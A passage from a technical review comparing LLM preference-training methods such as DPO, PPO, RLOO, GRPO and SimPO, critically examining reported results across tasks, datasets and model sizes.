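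The task also seems to matter. Even the tuned SimPO trailed DPO on GSM8K, by 4.0 points at 7B and 1.5 at 14B. Tuning could still explain part of the gap, because 20 was the largest $\beta$ in the grid and a larger value might have done better. Model size also complicates the comparison, since SimPO came first in Li's own 7B runs with the same listed settings. Bad settings therefore can't be the whole explanation, unless they hurt a larger model less.

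On this evidence, tuning probably accounts for much of the 11.5-point deficit and the task for some of it. A direct test could try seven values of $\beta$ with four margins each. This would take less than seven hours on one GPU, since Li's SimPO runs at this size took about 14 minutes each.

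## Does training on the model's own samples beat training on fixed preference pairs?

Pairwise losses trained on the same pairs give similar results once researchers tune them. A bigger change is to replace the fixed pairs with answers that the model writes during training. This takes more work, because the model has to keep generating answers and something has to score them.

Rafailov and colleagues argued in 2023 that training on the model's own samples was unnecessary, since DPO did better than PPO in their tests on film reviews and Reddit summaries. Three studies in 2024 compared the two methods again, and each got a different result.

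### A simpler online method beats PPO and DPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that the problem was PPO, not online training. PPO uses a value network and clipping to control noisy updates, which do great damage when a model is trained from scratch. An SFT model starts out much better. In their Llama model, the most likely next token usually had about 60% of the probability and the top 16 had over 90%, which should make the updates less noisy.

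Two tests supported this. In the first, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off did no harm. The second varied $\lambda$, which sets how much PPO's advantage estimates rely on the value network's predictions instead of the reward the answer received. The less PPO relied on the predictions, the more reward it obtained.

They therefore went back to REINFORCE and to a version of it called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples $k$ answers to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as each answer's baseline. They also tested RAFT, a form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that applies best-of-N cloning to $k$ fresh answers per prompt. GPT-4 compared the results on 1,000 test prompts with reference summaries or, for the dialogue dataset HH, with the answer that human labellers had preferred. The win rates were:

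| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Pythia 6.9B | HH, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, $k=4$ | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, $k=2$ | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

According to the abstract, REINFORCE-style methods outperform both PPO and DPO. Of these methods, only RLOO beat DPO in all three settings. Plain REINFORCE, with one sample per prompt, lost to DPO on both HH models.

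PPO's 32.0% win rate on Llama looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair measure of the method. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for four-sample RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. GPT-4 chose the more helpful answer, and answers as short as PPO's will seldom win that comparison. PPO also scored lower than REINFORCE on the reward it was trained to maximize.

Unequal tuning doesn't obviously explain the failure. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and RAFT and two for PPO, but they settled on $10^{-6}$ throughout, the lowest rate in both grids. An even lower rate might have suited PPO better. They list no learning-rate search for DPO.

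### PPO wins after changes to its implementation

Two months later, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reported that PPO beats DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They made three changes to a standard PPO implementation:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread, so that the size of an update doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.
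- A larger batch averages each update over more answers. The baseline used 64.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the model in training, so the KL penalty no longer ties it to the original SFT model.

They also tested an iterative form of DPO. In each round the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The table shows scores for dialogue with Llama 2 7B and for APPS, a set of programming problems, with Code Llama 34B:

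| Method | HH, mean reward | APPS, introductory (%) | APPS, interview (%) | APPS, competition (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| DPO | 0.611 | | | |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| PPO, baseline | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

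The HH rewards come from a model that was not used in the training. The APPS figures are the share of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs.

The three changes hardly matter on dialogue, where baseline PPO already beats both forms of DPO, but they reverse the ranking on programming. On APPS, baseline PPO does much worse than iterative DPO at every level of difficulty, and normalising the advantages is enough to put it ahead. Testing only the baseline there would have shown a clear win for DPO.

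The abstract's claim that PPO surpasses the other methods in all cases is too strong. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, while the SFT model solved 30.0%. PPO beat iterative DPO, which solved 20.9%, only because it lowered the SFT model's score less.

Xu and colleagues paid less attention to DPO's training settings than to PPO's. For DPO, they varied the starting model and the preference pairs. On CodeContest, a harder programming set, they trained DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset. The SFT model passed 15.2% of the test problems, PPO passed 22.4%, and DPO passed none, with much of its output meaningless. This shows that DPO can collapse on pairs the model didn't generate, but another $\beta$ or learning rate might have prevented the collapse, because DPO's best $\beta$ varies widely between tasks.

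The choice of data also exaggerates PPO's lead over DPO in the safety experiment. In the SafeRLHF dataset, the preferred answer is the more helpful one if both are safe, and the safer one otherwise. In the main results for Llama 2, PPO scored +1.69 on helpfulness and DPO scored −2.86. But Xu and colleagues had removed every pair with two safe answers from the DPO data, and only those pairs reward helpfulness. With these pairs left in, DPO scored +2.46 on helpfulness, although its share of safe answers fell from 95.8% to 80.8%. PPO still did better from the same starting model, scoring +4.47 on helpfulness with 99.6% of its answers safe.

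On dialogue, training DPO on fresh samples narrowed PPO's lead from 12 points to 8. When GPT-4 compared PPO with ordinary DPO, it preferred PPO 42% of the time and DPO 30%. Against iterative DPO, it preferred PPO 36% of the time and iterative DPO 28%.

### Better data is worth more than a better algorithm

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with other factors. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2, and scored each trained model on 11 benchmarks covering facts, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They first ran DPO on 14 preference datasets. The resulting models' average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three scored below the SFT model's 56.8.

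They then ran DPO and PPO on the same labelled pairs from five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to about 61,000 pairs:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beats DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. Ivison and colleagues call the advantage statistically significant, and a paired t-test on the five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the choice of data has a much larger effect. Under DPO, moving from the worst of these datasets to the best adds 6.3 points. A much smaller change to the data, ranking UltraFeedback's answers by the average of their ratings on separate qualities instead of by a single overall rating, also adds 0.7 points.

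A range over 14 datasets will naturally be wider than a gap between two algorithms, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the data. But even the gap between the top two datasets is larger than the gap between the algorithms, with UltraFeedback beating Nectar at full size by 1.8 points.

PPO's average advantage over DPO also combines gains and losses. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on programming and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Its reported 2.3-point gain on safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO reduced safety severely and PPO reduced it less. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other on safety, and PPO was slightly worse on three of them.

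A better reward model improved PPO only slightly. Ivison and colleagues replaced their 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. When the SFT model wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one, the larger reward model raised the gain over the SFT model from 5.8 points to 10.3. When they used it for PPO training, the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because maths scores improved.

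All three studies trained on HH, so their results for that dataset can stand side by side:

| Study | Starting model | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | Llama 7B | GPT-4, wins against the dataset's preferred answers (%) | 61.9 | 32.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4, wins against the dataset's preferred answers (%) | 55 | 57 |
| Ivison and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Average over 11 benchmarks | 57.8 | 57.9 |

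DPO's win rate differs by 7 points between the first two rows, while PPO's differs by 25. The PPO implementation is therefore the most likely source of the disagreement, although the base models differ too. Small batches weren't the cause, since Ahmadian and colleagues used batches of 2,048 on Llama, and Xu and colleagues got good dialogue results even with batches of 64.

The near-tie in the last row is partly due to the choice of benchmarks. For example, preference training hardly changed factual knowledge, so including benchmarks that test it dilutes any difference between the algorithms. On AlpacaEval 2 alone, PPO led DPO by an average of 3.4 points across the five datasets.

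### Why fresh answers might help

The reward model in these experiments learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so online training has no extra information about what people want, and it isn't obvious that it should help. The usual explanation for any advantage is that the fixed pairs have limited coverage. As training changes the model, it begins to write answers unlike any in the dataset, and the fixed pairs can't correct them.

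Xu and colleagues give a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The data holds a single pair, in which the first answer beats the second. If the trained model gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$, for any value of $a$. A model that always writes the first answer is optimal, but so is one that writes it 10% of the time and the unseen third answer 90% of the time. PPO would never produce the second model, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes.

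The example depends on that zero probability. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that DPO has exactly one optimum when both the reference model and the process that supplies the pairs give every answer a nonzero probability. Real language models do give every answer a nonzero probability, but a finite dataset contains almost none of the possible answers, so the loss still leaves most of them unconstrained. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model's scores for unseen answers were also inaccurate, but PPO sampled those answers during training, so the KL penalty applied to them.

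### Testing the explanations

Comparing PPO with DPO can't isolate the effect of sampling because the two methods differ in too many other ways. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training and changed only where the answers came from. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and relabelled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline runs trained on these pairs. For the online runs, a smaller preference model learned from the same pairs and then ranked the answers that the language model wrote during training. The language models being trained had 770 million parameters.

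The online runs reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. They did so even though the offline runs had more tuning. Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs over several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, but used a single configuration for the online runs, which earlier work had tuned on summarisation. They matched the runs on KL divergence, not compute, so the result doesn't show that online training works better for a fixed amount of compute.

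They then tested coverage directly by saving every pair from an online run, shuffling the pairs, and training a new model on them offline. This model was trained on exactly the same answers as the online model, in a different order, so the two should have performed equally well if coverage alone explained the gap. On most of the datasets, shuffled training did little better than ordinary offline training. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only when the order was thoroughly mixed.

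So the dataset has to contain the right answers, and the model has to train on them at about the time when it would generate them itself. This refines the coverage explanation but doesn't refute it, because a fixed set of pairs falls short on both coverage and timing.

Tang and colleagues also tested four other explanations:

- *The offline answers are too poor.* They built pairs from the answers of a finished online model, which had a high win rate. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model.
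- *Offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad.* The preference models did classify pairs better than the offline models did. But among the offline models, better classification didn't go with better writing. The online models wrote the best answers and classified the fixed pairs correctly less than half the time.
- *The loss is at fault.* They replaced IPO with plain supervised training on the winner of each pair. The online advantage remained on the datasets other than Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, shuffled data worked about as well as online training.
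- *The models are too small.* With models of up to 11 billion parameters the gap narrowed, but slowly.

The supervised result suggests that timing matters most when the loss lowers the probability of answers. A model can imitate a good answer at any stage, but lowering the probability of a bad answer removes a real mistake only if the model currently writes that answer. If the model would hardly ever write it, the change mainly shifts probability among other answers. Consistent with this reading, the probability of the winning answers in the original pairs fell during training, and it fell most in the offline runs. The offline models were widening the gap between winning and losing answers by making both less likely, which the DPO loss also allows.

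One change that did help offline training was drawing at least one answer in each pair from the SFT model, where training begins. This supports using a model's own answers for DPO even when continuous sampling is too expensive. All of this evidence comes from fairly small models and a simulated judge.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, studied when sampling from the model matters. They gave a language model artificial goals based on the length of its answers, and varied how many answers PPO collected before updating on them. When PPO collected more answers at once, later updates used answers from an outdated version of the model.

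Fresher samples gave better results when the goal was to write as briefly as possible, which the SFT model rarely did. They made almost no difference when the goal was the dataset's average length of 203, which the model already tended to produce. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on simulated human preferences also did better with fresher samples. Online training should therefore help most when people want answers that the SFT model seldom writes. This could explain part of the variation between published results, since studies start from different SFT models.

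Tajwar and colleagues found that smaller batches work better, whereas Xu and colleagues got large gains from bigger ones. The two findings are compatible if Xu and colleagues increased the number of answers per update, which would reduce noise. Tajwar and colleagues kept that number at 64 and changed only how many answers they collected in advance, so their bigger batches meant staler answers.

### Samples, negative examples or the loss?

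Tajwar and colleagues separate two features that RLOO and PPO combine: training on fresh samples, and learning from negative examples by pushing down the probability of worse answers. DPO learns from negative examples but doesn't train on fresh samples, while RAFT does the reverse.

The win rates from Ahmadian and colleagues fill three of the four combinations, here as averages over their three settings:

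| | Pushes down worse answers | Only imitates better answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples | RLOO, $k=2$: 61.3 | RAFT, $k=2$: 56.1 |
| Fixed data | DPO: 55.8 | SFT on preferred answers: not reported |

Either feature alone gives about 56%, and both together give 61%, which agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion that the benefits are complementary. The comparison of RLOO with RAFT is cleaner than the one with DPO, because RLOO and RAFT use the same reward model and the same number of samples. RLOO's lead over RAFT falls from 5.2 points with two samples to 2.4 with four, perhaps because the best of four answers is a better example to imitate. DPO differs from RLOO in its data, its loss and its lack of a reward model, so that 5.5-point gap can't all be attributed to sampling.

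RAFT also depends more than RLOO on accurate scores. It learns from only one answer per prompt, so a scoring error can make it imitate the wrong one. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's training reward fell much further than RLOO's.

These results bear on GRPO, which has become a common choice for problems with checkable answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the answer itself, while RLOO leaves that answer out. For a group of $k$ answers, the two advantages differ only by a constant factor:

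$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{k-1}{k}\,\big(r_i-\bar r_{-i}\big)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average over the group and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average over the other answers. In the earlier example of one right attempt in four, GRPO's advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 become 1 and −0.33 under RLOO. Without GRPO's optional division by the spread, and without clipping, the two methods differ only in the size of the update. RLOO's lead over RAFT is therefore indirect evidence that GRPO should beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning. But that evidence comes from chat and summaries, and the result could differ on maths, where a checking program seldom scores a worse answer above a better one.

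GRPO's link with DPO is nearly as close. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives it for rewards that are either right or wrong, ignoring clipping. Suppose $m$ of $K$ answers to a prompt are right and $n$ are wrong. With division by the spread, the direction in which GRPO moves the model is

$$g=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar s^{+}-\bar s^{-}\big)$$

where $\bar s^{+}$ is the average gradient of the log-probability of the right answers and $\bar s^{-}$ is the same for the wrong ones. DPO's update also consists of the gradient for a better answer minus the gradient for a worse one. The two methods weight these differences in their own ways. GRPO gives most weight to prompts that the model gets right half the time, and DPO to pairs that it still orders wrongly. The remaining difference is where the answers come from, and the formula says nothing about that.

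If GRPO learns mainly from the contrast between right and wrong answers, it shouldn't need large groups. *It Takes Two* reports that two answers per prompt work as well as sixteen, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide estimates that using two makes training about four times faster, because generation takes 60% of the training time and using two cuts generation time to an eighth. But those figures give a speed-up of only about 2.1 times, because the other 40% is unchanged. A larger speed-up would also require faster updates.

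The model learns from a pair of answers only when one is right and the other wrong. If the model solves a problem half the time, 50% of pairs meet this condition. If it solves the problem 10% of the time, only 18% of pairs do, but 81% of groups of sixteen contain both a right and a wrong answer. The guide therefore recommends pairs for problems that the model solves 30% to 70% of the time, and larger groups for hard ones.

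## Does the ranking hold on another task or a larger model?

Most of the comparisons so far cover one or two tasks and a narrow range of model sizes. Developers who rely on them usually have a different task, and often a larger model. If method A beats method B by three points on summaries but loses by three on dialogue, the ranking depends on the task, and more careful measurement won't produce a single ranking for both.

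### Eighteen methods on summaries and dialogue

Spangher and colleagues ran one of the broadest comparisons, with more than 3,500 training runs on Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering the prompts in HH. Each task had its own SFT model, and every algorithm got the same small tuning grid. The number of algorithms is sixteen in the paper's introduction, seventeen in its abstract and eighteen in its table of win rates.

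The win rates are against the SFT model. Two evaluators produced them, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller one is probably the reward model used in training, since its size matches, so its verdicts may be a proxy reward. Eight of the methods did as follows:

| Method | Summaries, 2B evaluator | HH, 2B evaluator | Summaries, 7B evaluator | HH, 7B evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
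| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| DPO (online) | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 62 | 64 | 67 |
| RSO | 58 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| PPO | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 64 | 52 | 68 | 58 |
| IPO | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 |

With the 2B evaluator, IPO ties for first on summaries at 66%, but on HH it beats the model it started from only 48% of the time. Best-of-N cloning falls from 64% to 52%. Both methods fall by similar amounts with the 7B evaluator, and IPO's 18-point drop is several times the sampling error on 200 prompts. The abstract still lists IPO and best-of-N cloning as consistently top-performing. GRPO and REINFORCE with a baseline fit that description better, since both are in the top three in every column.

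The ranking also depends on the evaluator. GRPO leads on summaries by six points with the 7B evaluator, but with the 2B evaluator it is a point behind IPO and REINFORCE with a baseline.

Across all eighteen methods, the rankings on the two tasks are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 using the 7B evaluator (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Much of that correlation comes from weak methods that do badly on both tasks. Among the nine best methods on summaries, it is only 0.44. Comparing a narrower range of methods tends to lower a correlation, but a developer would be choosing from those nine, so the lower figure is more relevant.

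The DPO row is for an online version of DPO, so it isn't evidence about ordinary offline DPO. This version must also use $\beta$ differently, because its best run on summaries had $\beta=0$. At that value the usual DPO loss is constant at 0.69, so the model would learn nothing.

IPO's fall may also be due more to tuning than to the task. Spangher and colleagues first filtered the runs by reward and by word overlap with reference answers. The IPO run they list as best for HH had a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, ten times the rate of their best run on summaries. A run with a lower learning rate might have earned less reward but won more comparisons.

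Spangher and colleagues report that some models collapsed into repeating the same output, which sometimes earned artificially high rewards. One sample summary is the fragment "increa" repeated over and over, and another is just the letter A. They don't give the rewards for these two summaries, but a comparison based on reward alone could rank a collapsed model near the top.

### Different methods win on different qualities

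A win rate combines several qualities into one score. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured five such qualities separately. They trained an SFT version of LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general and safety data. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the resulting answers with reference answers.

Factuality and conciseness are the percentages of answers at least as good as the reference. Safety combines general harmlessness with how rarely the model accepts harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Proactivity measures whether a refusal comes with useful guidance, and diversity measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ. On AlpacaEval prompts and, for safety and proactivity, the harmful prompts of BeaverTails, the scores were:

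| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 91.7 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 80.3 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

Each of the four preference methods ranks first on at least one quality, although KTO leads on factuality by less than a point. DPO is the safest and most proactive but the least concise. Janiak and colleagues connect these results to DPO's long answers, which leave room for advice after a refusal but are excessive for an ordinary question. The method with the best overall win rate would therefore depend on how much weight the judge gives each quality.

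PPO's conciseness score is doubtful. The table uses a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's choice of words fairly random. Janiak and colleagues also tested at 0.1, but their figures for that setting conflict. One table gives PPO 58.4% for conciseness on the AlpacaEval prompts, the best of the five, while another gives an error rate of 82.9%, which would make its score 17.1%, the worst of the five. Their conclusion that PPO best balances conciseness and proactivity depends on the first figure.

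The safety ranking also changed with another model. With LLaMA at a temperature of 1.0, DPO accepted 11.0% of the harmful BeaverTails requests and KTO accepted 28.6%. With Qwen2, DPO accepted more than KTO, at 42.4% compared with 16.9%. KTO also accepted fewer harmful requests than both DPO and ORPO on all three safety test sets with Qwen2, but there are no results for PPO on that model.

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off between benchmarks when they trained an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO. DPO scored lowest on GSM8K, with 33.6% against about 38% for the others, but highest on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. CPO scored highest on GSM8K and lowest on TruthfulQA.

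Saeidi and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods, because IPO scored higher on MT-Bench in the same experiment, 7.60 to KTO's 7.51. The model that training started from mattered more. After an SFT stage, DPO scored 6.75 on MT-Bench and KTO 6.65, but when both started from the base model, KTO scored 6.10 and DPO only 4.92.

The order can change even among instruction-tuned models of similar size. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares its new method with existing ones on MT-Bench. Of the existing preference methods, ORPO had the lowest score on Llama 3 8B, at 8.8, and the highest on Mistral 7B, at 9.1. Differences of a few tenths on 80 questions are weak evidence that ORPO is the worst on one model or the best on the other, but they don't support a fixed ranking.

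### Prompts unlike the training data

A fixed test set usually resembles the training data, but users may ask for something else. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise Reddit posts and then tested it on news articles. A GPT-5-nano judge compared the summaries with human-written ones.

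They also tried a remedy. A larger model wrote summaries of the news articles, and each became the preferred answer in a pair with the human summary as the rejected one. SFT used only the preferred summaries, and GRPO used a reward model trained on the pairs. The win rates of four methods were:

| Method | Trained on Reddit, tested on Reddit | Trained on Reddit, tested on news | Trained on synthetic news data, tested on news |
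|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

KTO beats GRPO by 18 points on Reddit posts but trails it by 8 on news, because KTO loses 30 points between Reddit posts and news while GRPO loses only 4. A developer who tested only on Reddit posts would have picked the worse method for news.

Online training also did better in an earlier study of the same transfer, *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024), where models trained on Reddit summaries won 8.5% of comparisons on news after PPO and 6.0% after DPO. The advantage isn't universal, though. When Karouzos and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B instead of Llama, GRPO reached only 42.8% on news, compared with 39.1% for the untrained base model.

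Synthetic news data nearly removed the differences between methods. The range across the four rows shrank from 23 points to 3, and plain SFT came first. This agrees with Ivison and colleagues' finding that changing the data matters more than changing the algorithm.

The scores in the last column are inflated, because training pushed the models toward the larger model's summaries and away from human ones, and the judge then compared the models' output with human summaries. Karouzos and colleagues also found that this training made the models' summaries much less varied.

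### A maths ranking that did not reverse

Li makes broader claims about both tasks and model sizes. He compared SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and three versions of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models, again training on GSM8K problems. He then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems, and on three general benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Here are the five methods with scores on all of them, with SGRPO as the version of GRPO that did best:

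| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of three general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The gap between the best and worst method shrinks from 19.3 points on GSM8K to 0.54 on MATH. Li also describes the ranking as inverted, because SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth. But 0.54 points is 27 problems out of 5,000, and the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points. The differences on MATH are therefore too small to rank the five methods, and another 5,000 problems could easily put them in a different order.

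The shrinking gap is real, but SimPO accounts for more than half of the original spread. Without it, the GSM8K range is 8.9 points.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The results fit this, but they don't show that the algorithms would perform equally well on MATH after training on problems like those in MATH. On the general benchmarks, the untrained model averages 59.30, in the middle of the trained models' averages. Training on GSM8K had almost no effect on these benchmarks, so the methods had little opportunity to differ. MATH scores may be close for the same reason. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained 14-billion-parameter models on maths solutions, the pairwise losses gave different results from the pointwise ones on competition problems.

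### Did SimPO go from worst to best?

Li's best-known result is about model size. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for six of the eight algorithms. The last column gives the 7B models' accuracy under a looser rule for finding the answer in the model's output.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 | |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 | 18.35 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
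| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 | 14.44 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 | | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 | 15.31 | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 | 6.90 | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 | | | |

Under the strict rule, SimPO ranks last of the five offline methods at every size up to 3B but first at 7B. The order at 7B is the reverse of the order at 1.5B, except that IPO and KTO stay in the same order relative to each other.

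But each 7B score effectively comes from one run. Li trained several of the models with two seeds, but the data-order bug made the runs identical. He fixed the bug and repeated the training at 1.5B and 3B, but not at 7B. At 1.5B, SimPO's score fell from 43.4% in the original run to an average of 38.7% in the corrected runs. This 4.7-point drop is more than twice SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at 7B, so its first place there could be luck.

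First place also depends on the scoring rule. Under the looser rule, SimPO ranks fourth of the five methods, four points behind DPO and less than one point ahead of SFT. SimPO's large deficit at 1.5B disappears at 7B under either rule, but this substantial change with size doesn't make SimPO the best method for larger models.

Size may not be the cause, because Li changed the training method at the same time. At 7B he used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The main runs at smaller sizes updated all the weights. To check whether this mattered, he repeated three methods at 3B with LoRA:

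| Method, 3B | All weights, original run | All weights, after the bug fix | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.04 | 18.35 | 18.04 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 14.44 | 16.00 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 6.90 |

Li takes the small differences as evidence that LoRA doesn't explain the reversal. The check is incomplete, because he had no 7B runs that updated all the weights. LoRA could make no difference at 3B and still help SimPO at 7B. Two of the three LoRA scores also equal the original scores to the last digit. Li doesn't comment on this, but it is strange, because models trained differently would rarely solve exactly the same number of problems.

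He also attributes the 67.9-point rise in DPO's score between 3B and 7B to model scale. But the untrained model's score rises by 65.1 points, mostly because the 3B model seldom uses the required answer format. DPO's gain over the untrained model grows only from 5.3 to 8.0 points.

The results for online training also change with model size. SGRPO trails DPO by 1.5 points at 0.5B and leads it by 8.9 at 1.5B. Li suggests that the larger model solves enough problems to learn from its own successes. GRPO needs groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and Li used groups of four. If every problem were equally hard, the untrained models' accuracies imply that 58% of groups would have this mix at 0.5B and 77% at 1.5B. This supports his explanation only moderately, and he didn't run SGRPO at 3B or 7B to see whether the lead continued.

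### What small models can tell us about large ones

The evidence is mixed on whether differences between methods shrink or grow with model size, so results on small models are hard to extrapolate to larger ones. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* compares methods on HH with models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. PPO gained more than DPO from the increase from 1 billion to 6.9 billion. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the advantage of online training narrowed slowly as model size increased to 11 billion parameters.

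*SRPO* (2026) proposes a method that trains a model partly on its own reflections on earlier attempts, and compares it with GRPO at three model sizes. The method beat GRPO by 7.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.3 at 8 billion and 3.8 at 32 billion. Between the last two sizes, the lead fell by 0.75 points per doubling. At that rate it would disappear at around a trillion parameters, but three results from the paper that proposed the method can't support an extrapolation that far.

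Differences between methods may be smaller in large models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that, with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% for the smallest model tested (9 billion parameters) to 1.9% for the largest (200 billion). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also describes it as expected that larger models have less to gain from the same reward model. If the whole gain is about two points, successful methods can't differ by much, though a method that damages the model can still fall far behind.

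That argument assumes the reward model stays the same. A developer training a very large model would probably use a better reward model, or a program that checks answers, and the gain might then be larger.

*Does RLHF Scale?* also compares PPO with GRPO and finds differences that a single score would not show. Both methods raised the reward, but PPO did so more steadily. GRPO moved the model further from its SFT starting point and made its answers much longer, but it generally preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, better than PPO did.

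Public controlled comparisons above 14 billion parameters exist but are narrow. Xu and colleagues compared PPO with iterative DPO on a 34-billion-parameter programming model, and *SRPO* compares its method with GRPO at 32 billion. Neither tests many offline losses side by side, which Gorbatovski and colleagues did at up to 14 billion.

Experiments on small models are still useful for finding out how a method works and where it can go wrong. For instance, they can show that a loss lowers the probability of good answers, or that a method needs a different learning rate. But a problem can be more or less severe in a larger model. For example, SimPO's poor results at 1.5 billion parameters would have been a bad reason to reject it at 7 billion.

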